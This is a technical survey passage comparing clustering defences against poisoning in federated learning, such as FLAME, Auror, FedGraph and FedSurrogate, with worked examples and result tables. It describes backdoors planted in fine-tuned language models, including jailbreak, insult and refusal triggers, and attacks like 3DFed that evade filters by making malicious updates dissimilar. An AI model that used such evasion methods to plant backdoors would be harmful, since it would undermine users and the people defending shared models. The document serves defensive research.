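The choice of coordinates can determine whether the majority requirement favours honest clients or attackers. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) find in *FedGraph* that when large language models are fine-tuned, malicious updates agree closely and honest ones are scattered. This pattern works against a filter that looks for density. Suppose six honest clients lie at 0, 3, 7, 10, 14 and 18, and four attackers lie between 5.0 and 5.3. With a minimum size of 6, the filter accepts all four attackers and only the two honest clients on either side of them. Attackers then make up 67% of the accepted clients, the highest share possible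 when four of the ten clients are attackers and at least six must be accepted.

Chen and colleagues keep *FLAME*'s two settings but apply them to different points. They link two clients in a graph if the cosine similarity of their updates is above 0.8. They then describe each client by its number of links, how often it lies on the shortest paths between other clients, and how close it is to the rest of the graph. Scattered honest clients all have few links, so they can lie close together in these coordinates even though their updates are far apart. Honest clients can then form the majority cluster, but only because the server compares clients by their places in the graph rather than directly by their updates.

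### Smaller minimum sizes

Lowering the minimum lets the server see more of the structure among the clients, but then it has to label what it finds. For the eleven clients with `min_samples` = 1, the results are:

| Minimum cluster size | Clusters | Does the server have to choose? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Six ordinary; three unusual; two attackers | Yes |
| 3 | Six ordinary with both attackers; three unusual | Yes |
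| 6 | Six ordinary | No |
| 7 | Six ordinary with both attackers | No |

With a minimum cluster size of 3, the server still has to choose between two clusters, and the larger one contains the attackers. A minimum of 2 separates the groups perfectly, but the server would need other evidence to accept the unusual honest clients without also accepting the attackers.

With a minimum of 6, the server cannot even use such evidence on whole groups, because HDBSCAN gives every noise point the same label, −1. The output no longer shows that three of the five rejected clients belong together and the other two form a separate group. The server would have to cluster the rejected clients again to recover these groups.

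*Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a defence that uses small minimum sizes. Its server first scores each client by how closely its model aligns with the shared model, then runs HDBSCAN on these scores. In round $r$ with $N$ clients, the minimum cluster size is

$$Q = \max\left(2,\ \lceil 0.2N - r \rceil\right)$$

With 100 clients, the minimum cluster size starts at 19 in the first round and falls by one per round until it reaches 2 in round 18. Several clusters can meet such a low minimum, so the server picks out the honest one by comparing their average scores, on the assumption that honest models align better with the shared model. This separate labelling rule can be wrong even if the clustering is perfect. A mistake is also harmful because, in the main version of the defence, the server withholds the new shared model from clients it judges malicious.

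*EnCAgg* (2026) clusters updates with DBSCAN and uses some clients that the server already knows to be honest as a guide to which clusters to accept. *FLAME* does not have this information. DBSCAN can label even these known clients as noise, though, if their updates are unusual.

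## K-means and HDBSCAN in the same experiments

In the worked examples, HDBSCAN with a majority-size cluster rejected attackers that two-cluster K-means accepted. A few research groups have tested defences built on each method against the same attacks on real models. The HDBSCAN defence usually blocked more attacks, especially when clients' data differed. But the defences differ in what they cluster and what they do afterwards, so these results are weak evidence about which algorithm is better.

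### FLAME against Auror

Nguyen and colleagues compared *FLAME* with Auror, the K-means defence that clusters one weight at a time, when they presented *FLAME* at the USENIX Security conference in 2022. They used three tasks:

- **Reddit:** predicting the next word in users' posts, with one user per client
- **CIFAR-10:** classifying small photographs
- **IoT traffic:** spotting malware in the network traffic of household devices, where the attacker wants the model to treat malware traffic as normal

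The attack was constrain-and-scale. Each attacker trains on clean and backdoored examples together, with a penalty for weights that look abnormal, and then scales the update to increase its effect on the average. The table gives attack success rate first and main-task accuracy second:

| | Reddit | CIFAR-10 | IoT traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – / 22.7% | – / 92.2% | – / 100% |
| Attack, no defence | 100% / 22.6% | 81.9% / 89.8% | 100% / 100% |
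| Auror | 100% / 22.5% | 100% / 26.1% | 100% / 96.6% |
| *FLAME* | 0% / 22.3% | 0% / 91.9% | 0% / 99.8% |

Accuracy on Reddit is low even without an attack because predicting the next word is hard. On CIFAR-10, the model did worse on both measures with Auror than with no defence. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a defence that rejects many honest updates and few poisoned ones increases the attackers' share of the average.

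Nguyen and colleagues attribute Auror's failure partly to its assumption that honest clients have IID data. That could explain the result on Reddit, where every user writes differently, but it explains the CIFAR-10 result less well, because they describe those data as highly IID when discussing the same table, though they call them non-IID elsewhere. The attack may matter more, because Shen and colleagues built Auror against attackers who change labels and then train normally, not against attackers who shape their weights to avoid detection. Nguyen and colleagues also wrote their own version of Auror and do not give the threshold they used to select weights, which Shen and colleagues had to adjust for each dataset.

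The 0% for *FLAME* comes from the whole system, which filters updates, shortens the long ones and adds noise. In another test on CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues put similar steps after K-means, with a fixed length limit of 1.0 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The attack success rate was 51.9% and the accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 0% and 89.9% for *FLAME*. But *FLAME* recalculates the length limit and the noise level in every round, so this test changed both of those as well as the clustering method. The fixed settings could account for much of the difference.

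In another of their experiments, which did not include K-means, the HDBSCAN filter did make a difference. With 40 attackers among 100 clients on the IoT task, a small amount of noise alone left the attack success rate at 100%. Adding the filter reduced it to 0%, but also reduced accuracy from 100% to 80.5%. Shortening long updates as well brought accuracy back to 100%.

### The filters without the later steps

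Nguyen and colleagues also report what each filter rejected and admitted under the same attack. They call their two measures the true positive rate (TPR) and the true negative rate (TNR), but define them by these formulas:

$$\text{"TPR"} = \frac{\text{poisoned models rejected}}{\text{all models rejected}} \qquad \text{"TNR"} = \frac{\text{honest models admitted}}{\text{all models admitted}}$$

As noted earlier, "TPR" usually means the share of attackers caught. "TNR" usually means the share of honest clients admitted.

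The paper's text does not always match the formulas. It describes "TNR" as a share of all benign models, which is the usual meaning. It also reports a "TPR" of 0% and a "TNR" of 100% for a test in which half the clients were malicious and the filter accepted everyone. Under the formulas, the "TPR" would be undefined, because the filter rejected nobody, and the "TNR" would be 50%.

The filter-only table itself does fit the formulas:

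| | Reddit | CIFAR-10 | IoT traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auror: rejected models that were poisoned | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Auror: admitted models that were honest | 90.0% | 90.0% | 70.2% |
| *FLAME*: rejected models that were poisoned | 22.2% | 23.8% | 59.5% |
| *FLAME*: admitted models that were honest | 100% | 86.2% | 100% |

On Reddit, *FLAME* admitted no poisoned models, so it caught every attacker, but 78% of the models it rejected were honest.

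The percentages also make it possible to work out the likely numbers of clients. Krum, which keeps a single update, kept a poisoned one on Reddit, and 9.1% of the models it rejected were poisoned. That is 9 out of 99, which points to ten attackers among 100 clients. The same reasoning gives 25 attackers among 100 clients for the IoT task. The results for Auror and *FLAME* then become:

| | Attackers caught | Honest clients wrongly rejected |
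|---|---|---|
| Reddit, Auror | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 |
| Reddit, *FLAME* | 10 of 10 | 35 of 90 |
| IoT traffic, Auror | 0 of 25 | 16 of 75 |
| IoT traffic, *FLAME* | 25 of 25 | 17 of 75 |

On Reddit, Auror seems to have rejected no clients, which would explain why its results there were almost identical to those with no defence. On the IoT task, both filters rejected about the same number of honest clients, but only *FLAME* caught any attackers.

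The CIFAR-10 figures are not consistent in this way. Attackers made up 23.8% of the models that *FLAME* rejected and 13.8% of those it admitted, so they must have been at least 13.8% of all clients. Auror rejected none of the attackers' models, and these made up 10% of the models it admitted, so attackers were at most 10% of all clients. These limits cannot both hold for the same clients in a single round. The two defences may have faced different numbers of attackers, or the figures may be averages over very different rounds.

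FoolsGold, which reduces the weight of clients whose updates resemble one another, filtered better than *FLAME* on Reddit, where it separated attackers from honest clients perfectly. But it caught no attackers on CIFAR-10. *FLAME* was the only defence in the table whose filter caught attackers on all three tasks and never admitted more poisoned models than honest ones.

### Uneven data and larger shares of attackers

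Nguyen and colleagues tested *FLAME* on CIFAR-10 as clients' data became less alike, raising the degree of non-IID data from 0% (IID) to 100% (one class per client). The filter admitted only benign models at low degrees but failed to detect the poisoned ones at high degrees. The attack success rate nevertheless stayed at 0% throughout, and accuracy fell only from 91.9% at a degree of 60% to 91.0% at 100%.

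Since the filter was admitting poisoned models, something else must have stopped the backdoor, and Nguyen and colleagues credit the noise. The result therefore shows that the whole system tolerates uneven data, but also that HDBSCAN fails under the same conditions as K-means. The small loss of accuracy is not very reassuring either, because the test measured one round late in training, when the model had almost finished learning and a single poor average could do little harm.

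They also ran an attack that uses unusual images as trigger inputs, this time with Dirichlet splits. *FLAME* stopped it at every level of unevenness they tried, and accuracy stayed close to that without a defence. Neither test included Auror, so the results do not show whether K-means would have failed sooner.

In another test, Nguyen and colleagues varied the share of attackers from 25% to 60% on all three tasks. They report that below 50%, the filter admitted only honest models and the attack always failed. This does not match the filter-only table, where 13.8% of the models admitted on CIFAR-10 were poisoned. Above 50%, the attackers could form the majority cluster, and the defence failed. Even then, the filter rejected some poisoned models on the image task, because they differed from one another.

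In the independent *SoK* benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found a less abrupt change. They raised the share of attackers among 50 clients from 10% to 48% on MNIST. *FLAME*'s accuracy against three untargeted attacks, averaged over IID and non-IID data, fell by about 20%, although the attackers were always a minority.

### An independent benchmark

The *SoK* benchmark is also the broadest comparison of Auror with *FLAME*. Zhang and colleagues ran both defenses on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with IID data and with a Dirichlet split at α = 0.5. They also had clients train in two ways, either taking a single training step per round or making several passes over their data before sending an update, as in federated averaging.

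The table shows the average attack success rate over seven attacks that alter the training data, most of them backdoors:

| Dataset | Training per round | Client data | No defence | Auror | *FLAME* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One step | IID | 77.7% | 13.4% | 11.8% |
| MNIST | Several passes | IID | 90.9% | 19.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | One step | IID | 72.2% | 8.7% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Several passes | IID | 41.6% | 17.9% | 21.4% |
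| MNIST | One step | Non-IID | 62.5% | 67.7% | 30.3% |
| MNIST | Several passes | Non-IID | 75.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | One step | Non-IID | 62.0% | 22.8% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Several passes | Non-IID | 55.8% | 56.7% | 20.3% |

With IID data, Auror and *FLAME* are about equally good, and Auror does slightly better on CIFAR-10. Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, reported 100% attack success against Auror. With non-IID data, Auror is little better than no defence in three of the four settings. Average attack success against Auror rises from 15% on IID data to 54% on non-IID data, while against *FLAME* it rises from 13% to 27%.

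We would expect this pattern if differences among honest clients cause K-means to group updates wrongly. It is the best available evidence for that explanation in complete defences, because the IID and non-IID tests use the same attacks and models. But the same differences could also cause errors in Auror's threshold or its vote across weights, and *FLAME*'s length limit and noise may compensate for clustering errors.

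A defense could block more backdoors and still produce a less accurate model. On non-IID CIFAR-10 with several passes per round, the model's accuracy was 68.9% with *FLAME* and 74.2% with Auror, which failed to block the backdoors.

Zhang and colleagues also tested eight attacks that manipulate the updates directly, mostly to ruin the model. *FLAME* kept accuracy higher than Auror in seven of the eight settings. The widest gap was on non-IID CIFAR-10 with one step per round, where accuracy averaged 51.7% with *FLAME* and 28.7% with Auror. Plain averaging reached 51.1% there, so *FLAME* gave almost no protection and Auror lowered accuracy by 22.4 percentage points.

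Multi-Krum, which does no clustering, beat both clustering defences against backdoors on CIFAR-10. It keeps the several updates that lie closest to their neighbours, and the average attack success rate against it stayed between 8% and 9% in all four CIFAR-10 settings. However, it requires a rough estimate of the number of attackers, and it did worse than *FLAME* on non-IID MNIST.

Auror was also slow. K-means is quick to run once, but Auror runs it separately for every weight, and its aggregation took 194 times as long as plain averaging. Zhang and colleagues count *FLAME* among the faster of the effective defences.

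Abacha and colleagues, who developed the rival defence *FedSurrogate*, compared *FLAME* with a different K-means defence called Snowball. Both defences caught nearly every attacker in all three backdoor attacks they faced. But Snowball rejected about 88% of the honest clients, or 14 of 16, compared with about 32% for *FLAME*. These are the average accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| | IID | Non-IID (α = 0.5) |
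|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.2% | 90.1% |
| *FLAME* | 88.6% | 83.3% |
| Snowball | 87.1% | 54.9% |

Here too, the K-means defence is close to *FLAME* on IID data and far behind it on non-IID data. Snowball normally combines K-means with a neural network that detects anomalies, but Abacha and colleagues left out that network's warm-up stage to fit their limit of 100 rounds. The high rejection rate may therefore be due more to the shortened version, or to how few clients Snowball is set to keep, than to K-means.

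None of these studies replaces K-means with HDBSCAN while leaving the rest of the defence unchanged. A server could easily run this test by giving both algorithms the same points, keeping the largest cluster from each, and using the same averaging step. The nearest equivalent is in *FLAME*, where Nguyen and colleagues replaced HDBSCAN with DBSCAN for the encrypted version and saw little change, but those two methods are closely related.

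### FLAME and FreqFed on language models

The results so far come mainly from small image models. HDBSCAN did much worse in a recent test by Chen and colleagues on large language models. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which have about seven billion weights each. Clients trained only a small set of added weights, about 17 million. Up to four of the ten clients were malicious, and each attacker poisoned half of its data.

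The attackers had four possible goals. A jailbreak makes the model answer harmful requests, and the other attacks make it insult the user, refuse ordinary requests or misjudge the sentiment of a sentence. For each goal, Chen and colleagues tried five kinds of trigger, such as the made-up word "BadMagic". Averaging their attack success rates over the three models and five triggers gives:

| Attacker's goal | No defence | *FLAME* | *FreqFed* | *FedGraph* |
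|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 41% | 43% | 42% | 5% |
| Insults | 42% | 41% | 43% | 1% |
| Refusal | 50% | 47% | 48% | 3% |
| Wrong sentiment | 67% | 76% | 67% | 41% |

*FLAME* and *FreqFed* both use HDBSCAN, and on average neither did noticeably better than plain averaging. *FedGraph*, the method Chen and colleagues propose, also uses HDBSCAN but had much lower attack success rates.

When the trigger was present, the *FedGraph* models gave the attacker's wrong sentiment 41% of the time, which contradicts the paper's headline claim of rates below 10%. But they gave it almost as often (40%) without the trigger, so most of these answers were probably ordinary mistakes, and the backdoor had little effect. In the jailbreak tests with no defence, the models answered harmful requests 42% of the time without the trigger and 41% with it, so the attack had weakened their safeguards in general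 and had not planted a working backdoor.

The fine-tuned models also predicted text poorly. Chen and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. It was about 256,000 with plain averaging, 101,000 with *FLAME* and 353 with *FedGraph*. Even 353 is very high for models of this kind, so the results may not carry over to fine-tuning that works well.

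The detection rates explain why *FLAME* failed. For the insult attacks on LLaMA, Chen and colleagues report how many attackers each filter caught and how many honest clients it rejected, using the ordinary definitions:

| | Attackers caught | Honest clients wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| *FLAME* | 19.0% | 49.5% |
| *FreqFed* | 23.3% | 51.7% |
| *FedGraph* | 95.5% | 2.3% |

The paper reports that *FLAME* caught an average of 15.94% of attackers, but its five results average 19.0%. With four attackers and six honest clients, *FLAME* accepted about 3.2 attackers and 3.0 honest clients per round, which raised the attackers' share from 40% to about 52%. As the earlier example with four tightly grouped attackers suggested, a filter that looks for the densest majority will favour attackers when their updates are more alike than those of honest clients.

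Unlike on CIFAR-10, noise did not make up for the filter's errors. When Chen and colleagues used *FLAME*'s noise step alone against the insult attacks, between 47% and 87% of trigger inputs still produced the attacker's output. Much more noise stopped every attack but reduced the model's output to nonsense.

### The similarity graph in FedGraph

*FedGraph* keeps *FLAME*'s HDBSCAN settings but clusters clients by their places in a graph, which links two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates is above 0.8. Three numbers describe the place of each client $i$:

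$$C_D(i) = \text{links of } i \qquad C_B(i) = \sum_{a,b} \frac{P_{ab}(i)}{P_{ab}} \qquad C_C(i) = \frac{1}{\sum_j d(i,j)}$$

- **Degree centrality**, $C_D$, is the number of clients linked to $i$.
- **Betweenness centrality**, $C_B$, measures how often $i$ lies on the shortest path between two other clients. For each pair of other clients $a$ and $b$, $P_{ab}$ counts the shortest paths between them, and $P_{ab}(i)$ counts those that pass through $i$.
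- **Closeness centrality**, $C_C$, is high when the distances $d(i,j)$ from $i$ to the other clients along the links are short.

The closeness formula does not work as printed if some clients have no path between them. The values Chen and colleagues report fit a common variant that counts only the clients that client $i$ can reach and lowers the score when it can reach few.

They give the three numbers for each client in two example rounds, with four attackers and six honest clients:

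| | Four attackers | Six honest clients |
|---|---|---|
| Honest clients scattered | (3, 0, 0.34) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Honest clients similar | (3, 0, 0.33 to 0.36) | (5, 0, 0.64 to 0.67) |

In both rounds, each attacker is linked only to the other three attackers. When the honest clients are scattered, they have no links, so all six have identical coordinates. HDBSCAN requires at least six clients in a cluster, and these six form one.

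Betweenness is zero for every client in these examples, but Chen and colleagues found it the most useful of the three numbers overall. Without it, *FedGraph* caught 84.5% of attackers instead of 95.5%. Some rounds must therefore have had more complicated graphs, in which certain clients linked otherwise separate groups.

Chen and colleagues also tried HDBSCAN after reducing the updates with PCA, but the insult attacks still succeeded on 25% to 78% of trigger inputs. Together, these tests suggest that the choice of points to cluster can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Chen and colleagues did not try K-means on the three graph numbers, although K-means with two clusters would have separated the clients correctly in both example rounds.

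### Changing min_samples and the number of attackers

Chen and colleagues describe `min_samples` = 1 as particularly important for language models because honest updates vary so much. Their own test gives only partial support:

| `min_samples` | Attackers caught | Honest clients wrongly rejected | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 2 | 96.0% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 93.0% | 4.7% | 0.4% |
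| 4 | 89.5% | 5.3% | 6.8% |

The results for 1 and 2 are almost the same, and the attack success rate rises clearly only at 4, mainly because one of the five attacks reached 26%. In the two example rounds, any value up to 5 should work because each honest client has five honest neighbours with almost the same coordinates.

The number of attackers made a bigger difference. A lone attacker has no other attacker to resemble, so it may have no links and look like a scattered honest client. *FedGraph* caught lone attackers only 30% to 40% of the time. These misses did little harm, because a single attacker succeeded only about 10% of the time on average, even without a defence. With three attackers, though, *FedGraph* caught only 17% of those using the trigger "Current year: 2024". That attack succeeded 34% of the time, slightly more often than with no defence.

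*FedGraph* worked fairly well on uneven data. When Chen and colleagues divided the data by text length, using a Dirichlet split at α = 0.1, it still detected 85% of attackers and wrongly rejected 5% of honest clients. Clients whose texts differ in subject or language might form different graphs.

Honest clients can also have the same graph numbers as attackers. Suppose four of the six honest clients have similar updates and the other two have updates unlike anyone else's. The four similar clients would each have three links, as would the four attackers. These eight clients would have nearly the same coordinates, so HDBSCAN would form its majority cluster from them. That cluster would contain at least two attackers and leave out both unusual honest clients.

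Attackers who know about *FedGraph* could avoid resembling one another. Chen and colleagues considered attackers who use fewer clients or poison less data, but did not test any who deliberately make their updates different. *MARS* describes an existing attack of this kind on image models, called 3DFed, which adds a different pattern of noise to each malicious update. In a test with four attackers among 20 clients, the cosine similarity between malicious updates was about −0.08, while two honest clients had a similarity of 0.77. With *FedGraph*'s threshold of 0.8, those attackers would have had no links to one another.

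## Honest clients rejected and attackers admitted

A filter can admit an attacker, which may let a backdoor into the shared model, or reject an honest client, which deprives the model of that client's data. Some defences add later steps to limit the harm from these errors. *FLAME* restricts how much any accepted update can change the model, mainly to limit the harm from admitted attackers. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha and colleagues, 2026) also re-examines the clients its filter rejects and readmits some of them.

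### Clipping and noise in FLAME

After HDBSCAN has selected $L$ of the $n$ clients, the *FLAME* server does the following:

1. It measures how far each client's model $W_i$ has moved from the previous shared model $G_{t-1}$, including the models it has rejected: $e_i = \|W_i - G_{t-1}\|$.
2. It takes the median of these lengths, $S_t$.
3. It shortens, or clips, every accepted change that is longer than the median:

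$$\tilde{W}_l = G_{t-1} + (W_l - G_{t-1}) \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{S_t}{e_l}\right)$$

4. It averages the clipped models with equal weight and adds random noise to every weight of the result:

$$G_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \tilde{W}_l + N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad \sigma = \lambda S_t$$

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Nguyen and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the IoT task and 0.001 for images and word prediction.

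Suppose the server accepts 60 clients, ten of them attackers, and the median length is 1. If each attacker sends a change of length 10, together they can move the unclipped average by up to 1.67. After clipping, they can move it by at most 0.17.

With an honest majority, the median length always lies within the range of honest lengths, but attackers can shift it inside that range. If 40 of 100 clients are attackers who all send very long changes, the median rises to about the 84th percentile of the honest lengths. If they all send very short ones, it falls to about the 17th, and the server clips most of the honest changes.

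On the IoT task, clipping to the median avoided two problems that fixed limits caused. A limit of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced main-task accuracy to 0%. With a limit of 10, the backdoor always succeeded once attackers had poisoned at least 35% of their data.

The noise is larger than it appears from λ, because the server adds it to every weight. The IoT model has about 507,000 weights, so the noise vector is about seven times as long as a typical client's change. But the noise points in a random direction, and its component along any one direction is only about 1% of the median length of the clients' changes. It therefore cannot cancel out a poisoned change. Presumably it instead disturbs the many small adjustments that a backdoor depends on, while honest training repairs the damage to the main task.

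### How much noise a server needs

Nguyen and colleagues tested the steps in combination on the IoT task, with 40 attackers among 100 clients. The table gives attack success rate first and main-task accuracy second:

| Noise σ | Noise only | Clustering and noise | Clustering, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 80.5% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.08 | 3.5% / 66.7% | 0% / 66.7% | 0% / 100% |
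| 0.10 | 0% / 54.2% | 0% / 66.1% | 0% / 87.6% |

With noise alone, the server needed σ = 0.10 to stop the backdoor completely, and accuracy fell to 54.2%. After clustering, it needed only a tenth as much noise to do the same.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that clustering and clipping each reduce the noise required. The table supports this only for clustering, because the lowest noise level they tested, 0.01, already worked without clipping. Clipping did improve accuracy, which is strange because the server adds the same noise to the average either way.

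A defence that relied on differential-privacy noise without clustering stopped the backdoor on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 91.9% for *FLAME*.

Even the full system can reduce accuracy. Against an attack that uses unusual images as trigger inputs, *FLAME* lowered the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 42.8% to 4.0%, but accuracy also fell from 84.3% to 79.3%.

### Poisoned updates close to honest ones

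When 80 attackers among 200 clients varied their updates gradually towards the honest ones, the filter alone failed completely, but the full system reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0% and kept accuracy at 100%.

The filter did hardly any better in the full system. Based on the figures, it accepted about 75 of the 80 attackers and only 37 of the 120 honest clients. About two thirds of the averaged updates therefore came from attackers, but clipping and noise still stopped the backdoor.

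Nguyen and colleagues explain that updates close to the honest ones have less effect, so the noise can average them out. But these updates were not weak, since they succeeded every time when the server used the filter alone. The test also lacks an obvious comparison with clipping and noise but no filter. Filtering raised the attackers' share of clients from 40% to about 67%, so the server might have done at least as well without clustering.

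### The proof and its limits

Nguyen and colleagues support the noise step with a proof based on differential privacy, a standard that limits how much a change in the training data can affect the result. If $M$ is the training procedure, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the clean and poisoned datasets, the standard requires that for any set of possible results $R$

$$P(M(D_1) \in R) \leq e^{\varepsilon} P(M(D_2) \in R) + \delta$$

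When ε is small, training on poisoned data gives nearly the same results as training on clean data. Nguyen and colleagues define a model as free of backdoors if it has enough of this protection.

However, *FLAME* sets ε to 395 for the IoT task, 3,705 for images and 4,191 for word prediction. Since $e^{395}$ is about $10^{171}$, the inequality permits almost any difference between the two results. The paper's proof that clustering and clipping reduce the noise required applies only to linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs. For neural networks, the paper relies on experiments, which are much better evidence for its method than the formal guarantee.

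Some later papers dispute *FLAME*'s robustness, and Nguyen and colleagues reply in the extended version of their paper. They say that one group had tested only the clustering step and has since corrected its claim. They also used the developers' code to rerun 3DFed, the attack that gives each malicious update its own pattern of noise. The developers had reported a 99.9% success rate against *FLAME* on CIFAR-10. Nguyen and colleagues measured 53.9% when they started from a model at the same stage of training, and 9.9% with more fully trained models, which is about chance level for ten classes.

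One study concludes that *FLAME* is effective against 3DFed, but the backdoor still worked about half the time in some tests, which is a weak result for a defence. On MNIST, the backdoor's success rate was 19% to 29%, and it rose as the starting model became better trained. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, identifies major inconsistencies in the threat models and test settings that attack and defence papers use, so comparing published figures is unlikely to settle whether *FLAME* stops 3DFed.

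### What the model loses when honest clients stay out

Clipping and noise cannot restore updates that the filter has rejected. If the filter rejects the same honest clients in every round, the errors all push the model in the same direction.

In a model with a single weight, the best value might be 0 for 80 honest clients and 5 for another 20. In each round, every client moves the weight halfway towards its own best value. If the server averages all the clients, the weight settles at 1. If it always rejects the 20, the weight settles at 0, where the 80 accepted clients send changes of zero and the rejected 20 still send changes of 2.5. The 20 keep looking unusual because the model never learns from the data that make them unusual.

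| | Squared error, 80 clients | Squared error, 20 clients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server accepts everyone | 1 | 16 | 4 |
| Server rejects the 20 | 0 | 25 | 5 |

The accepted clients are slightly better off, so their accuracy does not reveal the harm to the rejected clients. A neural network can often fit both kinds of data, and then rejecting the 20 clients would hurt them without helping anyone else.

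Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured the effect of losing a client's data in small groups of hospitals. For each simulated attack, Malkani also trained a control model with the attacking hospital simply absent. The total change in performance $M$ then splits into two parts:

$$M_{\text{attacked}} - M_{\text{clean}} = \underbrace{(M_{\text{control}} - M_{\text{clean}})}_{\text{lost honest data}} + \underbrace{(M_{\text{attacked}} - M_{\text{control}})}_{\text{damage from the attack}}$$

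In a group of six centres classifying skin lesions, one centre held 53% of the images. When it turned malicious, robust rules that weighted every centre equally lost 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points because its honest data were missing. They lost another 2.3 to 3.8 points to the attack itself. Among four hospitals predicting heart disease, the loss of the largest hospital's data lowered accuracy by 15.0 to 19.1 points, while the attack changed it by at most 2.6.

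Admitting the attacker can still be much worse than rejecting honest clients. When the rules gave centres with more data more weight, the attack by the largest skin-lesion centre lowered performance by 16.1 to 25.1 points.

Malkani tested the median, Krum and similar rules rather than clustering, but a clustering filter that rejected the same hospital would also lose its data. With six hospitals, *FLAME*'s minimum cluster size is four, so it could exclude two hospitals in every round. Larger hospitals could be excluded too. In the heart-disease group, most of the equal-weight rules gave the least influence to the smallest hospital, but in the skin-lesion group and a third group, on breast cancer, they tended to penalise larger ones. In all three groups, they gave less weight to the hospitals with the most unusual updates.

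### Second chances in FedSurrogate

Abacha and colleagues designed *FedSurrogate* to reduce these false rejections. It works in three stages.

**Clustering on selected layers.** The server measures how much clients disagree in each layer ℓ of the network. If $\Delta_i^\ell$ is client $i$'s change to that layer and $N$ is the number of clients, the disagreement is the average cosine distance over all pairs:

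$$d_\ell = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \frac{\Delta_i^\ell \cdot \Delta_j^\ell}{\|\Delta_i^\ell\|\,\|\Delta_j^\ell\|}\right)$$

One method runs HDBSCAN only on the five layers where client updates disagree most. It treats clients in the majority cluster as trusted and all others as suspect. This focuses the search on the layers where an attack may be easiest to see, but honest clients with different data can also cause such disagreement.

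**Re-examining both groups.** The server gives each client a second score, using a fixed set of middle and late layers. Let $w_j$ be the client's weights in those layers, $w^*$ the average weights of all clients, and $g^*$ the average change from the previous shared model:

$$s_j = \frac{(w_j - w^*) \cdot g^*}{\|w_j - w^*\|\,\|g^*\|}$$

The server rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and averages them over rounds, so that one unusual round is not enough to reject a client. It moves trusted clients with exceptionally high scores to the suspect group. It then returns suspects to the trusted group if their score is no higher than 0.4 or the median suspect's score, whichever is lower.

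The paper's text says that honest clients score high on this measure, but its algorithm contradicts this by readmitting clients that score low. Readmitting low scorers makes more sense in these experiments. A client scores high if it has moved farther than average in the average direction, and the attackers made five passes over their data in each round, while honest clients made two. The score may therefore partly detect the extra training, which an attacker could avoid.

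For each remaining suspect, the server replaces the five selected layers with those of the trusted client whose update is most similar, and leaves the other layers unchanged. In the final average, trusted clients have a weight of 1, readmitted clients 0.7, and clients with replaced layers 0.3.

In a round with 11 trusted clients, five readmitted clients and four attackers, the attackers still supply 7.6% of the average outside the selected layers, compared with 20% if all clients counted equally. An honest client that the server mistakes for an attacker also keeps some influence there. But it loses its contribution to the selected layers, where clients differ most and where its unusual data may have mattered.

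### False rejections compared

Abacha and colleagues compared *FedSurrogate* with seven other defences, using 20 clients, four of them malicious, and uneven data (Dirichlet α = 0.5). Besides *FLAME*, FoolsGold and Snowball, these were FedGrad, which compares changes in the last layer; AlignIns, which compares the directions and signs of updates; FLShield, which has trusted participants check updates on their own data; and SPMC, which reweights clients according to how well they agree with one another. Averaged over three backdoor attacks, the results were:

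| | CIFAR-10: attackers caught | CIFAR-10: honest rejected | CIFAR-100: attackers caught | CIFAR-100: honest rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FedSurrogate* | 99.4% | 7.5% | 99.3% | 5.4% |
| *FLAME* | 99.9% | 31.9% | 100% | 31.9% |
| Snowball | 100% | 87.6% | 100% | 87.6% |
| AlignIns | 33.0% | 41.5% | 98.6% | 14.9% |
| FoolsGold | 73.1% | 38.2% | 86.9% | 11.1% |
| FedGrad | 67.0% | 74.6% | 67.0% | 62.4% |
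| FLShield | 12.3% | 7.1% | 29.3% | 2.9% |
| SPMC | 1.0% | 7.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

FLShield and SPMC rejected few honest clients mainly because they rejected few clients of any kind. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, *FedSurrogate* rejected 1.1% to 1.2% of honest clients. Abacha and colleagues say that this rate was the lowest in every test, but their results contradict this. Against one attack on CIFAR-100, for example, FoolsGold caught more attackers than *FedSurrogate* and rejected 1.0% of honest clients, compared with *FedSurrogate*'s 7.9%.

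Fewer false rejections came with better accuracy. On CIFAR-100, average accuracy was 69.8% with plain averaging, 66.7% with *FedSurrogate* and 56.8% with *FLAME*, and both defences kept the attack success rate below 1%. Compared with plain averaging, *FLAME* lost 11.5 points with IID data and 13.0 points with uneven data, so rejecting clients with unusual data cannot explain most of its loss. The noise *FLAME* adds may be responsible, as *FedSurrogate* adds none.

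Adding *FedSurrogate*'s stages one at a time gives a better estimate of how much false rejections reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the stage that readmits suspected clients raised accuracy by 1.56 points, more than any other stage.

The rule for taking clients back also limits how many can return. No client can return with a score above the suspects' median, so at most half of the suspects return, rounding up. If the first stage trusts 11 of 20 clients, at most five of the nine suspects can return. If four of the suspects are attackers, all five honest ones could return, but with no attackers, the server would still treat at least four honest clients as malicious. Abacha and colleagues do not report a false-rejection rate for training without attackers.

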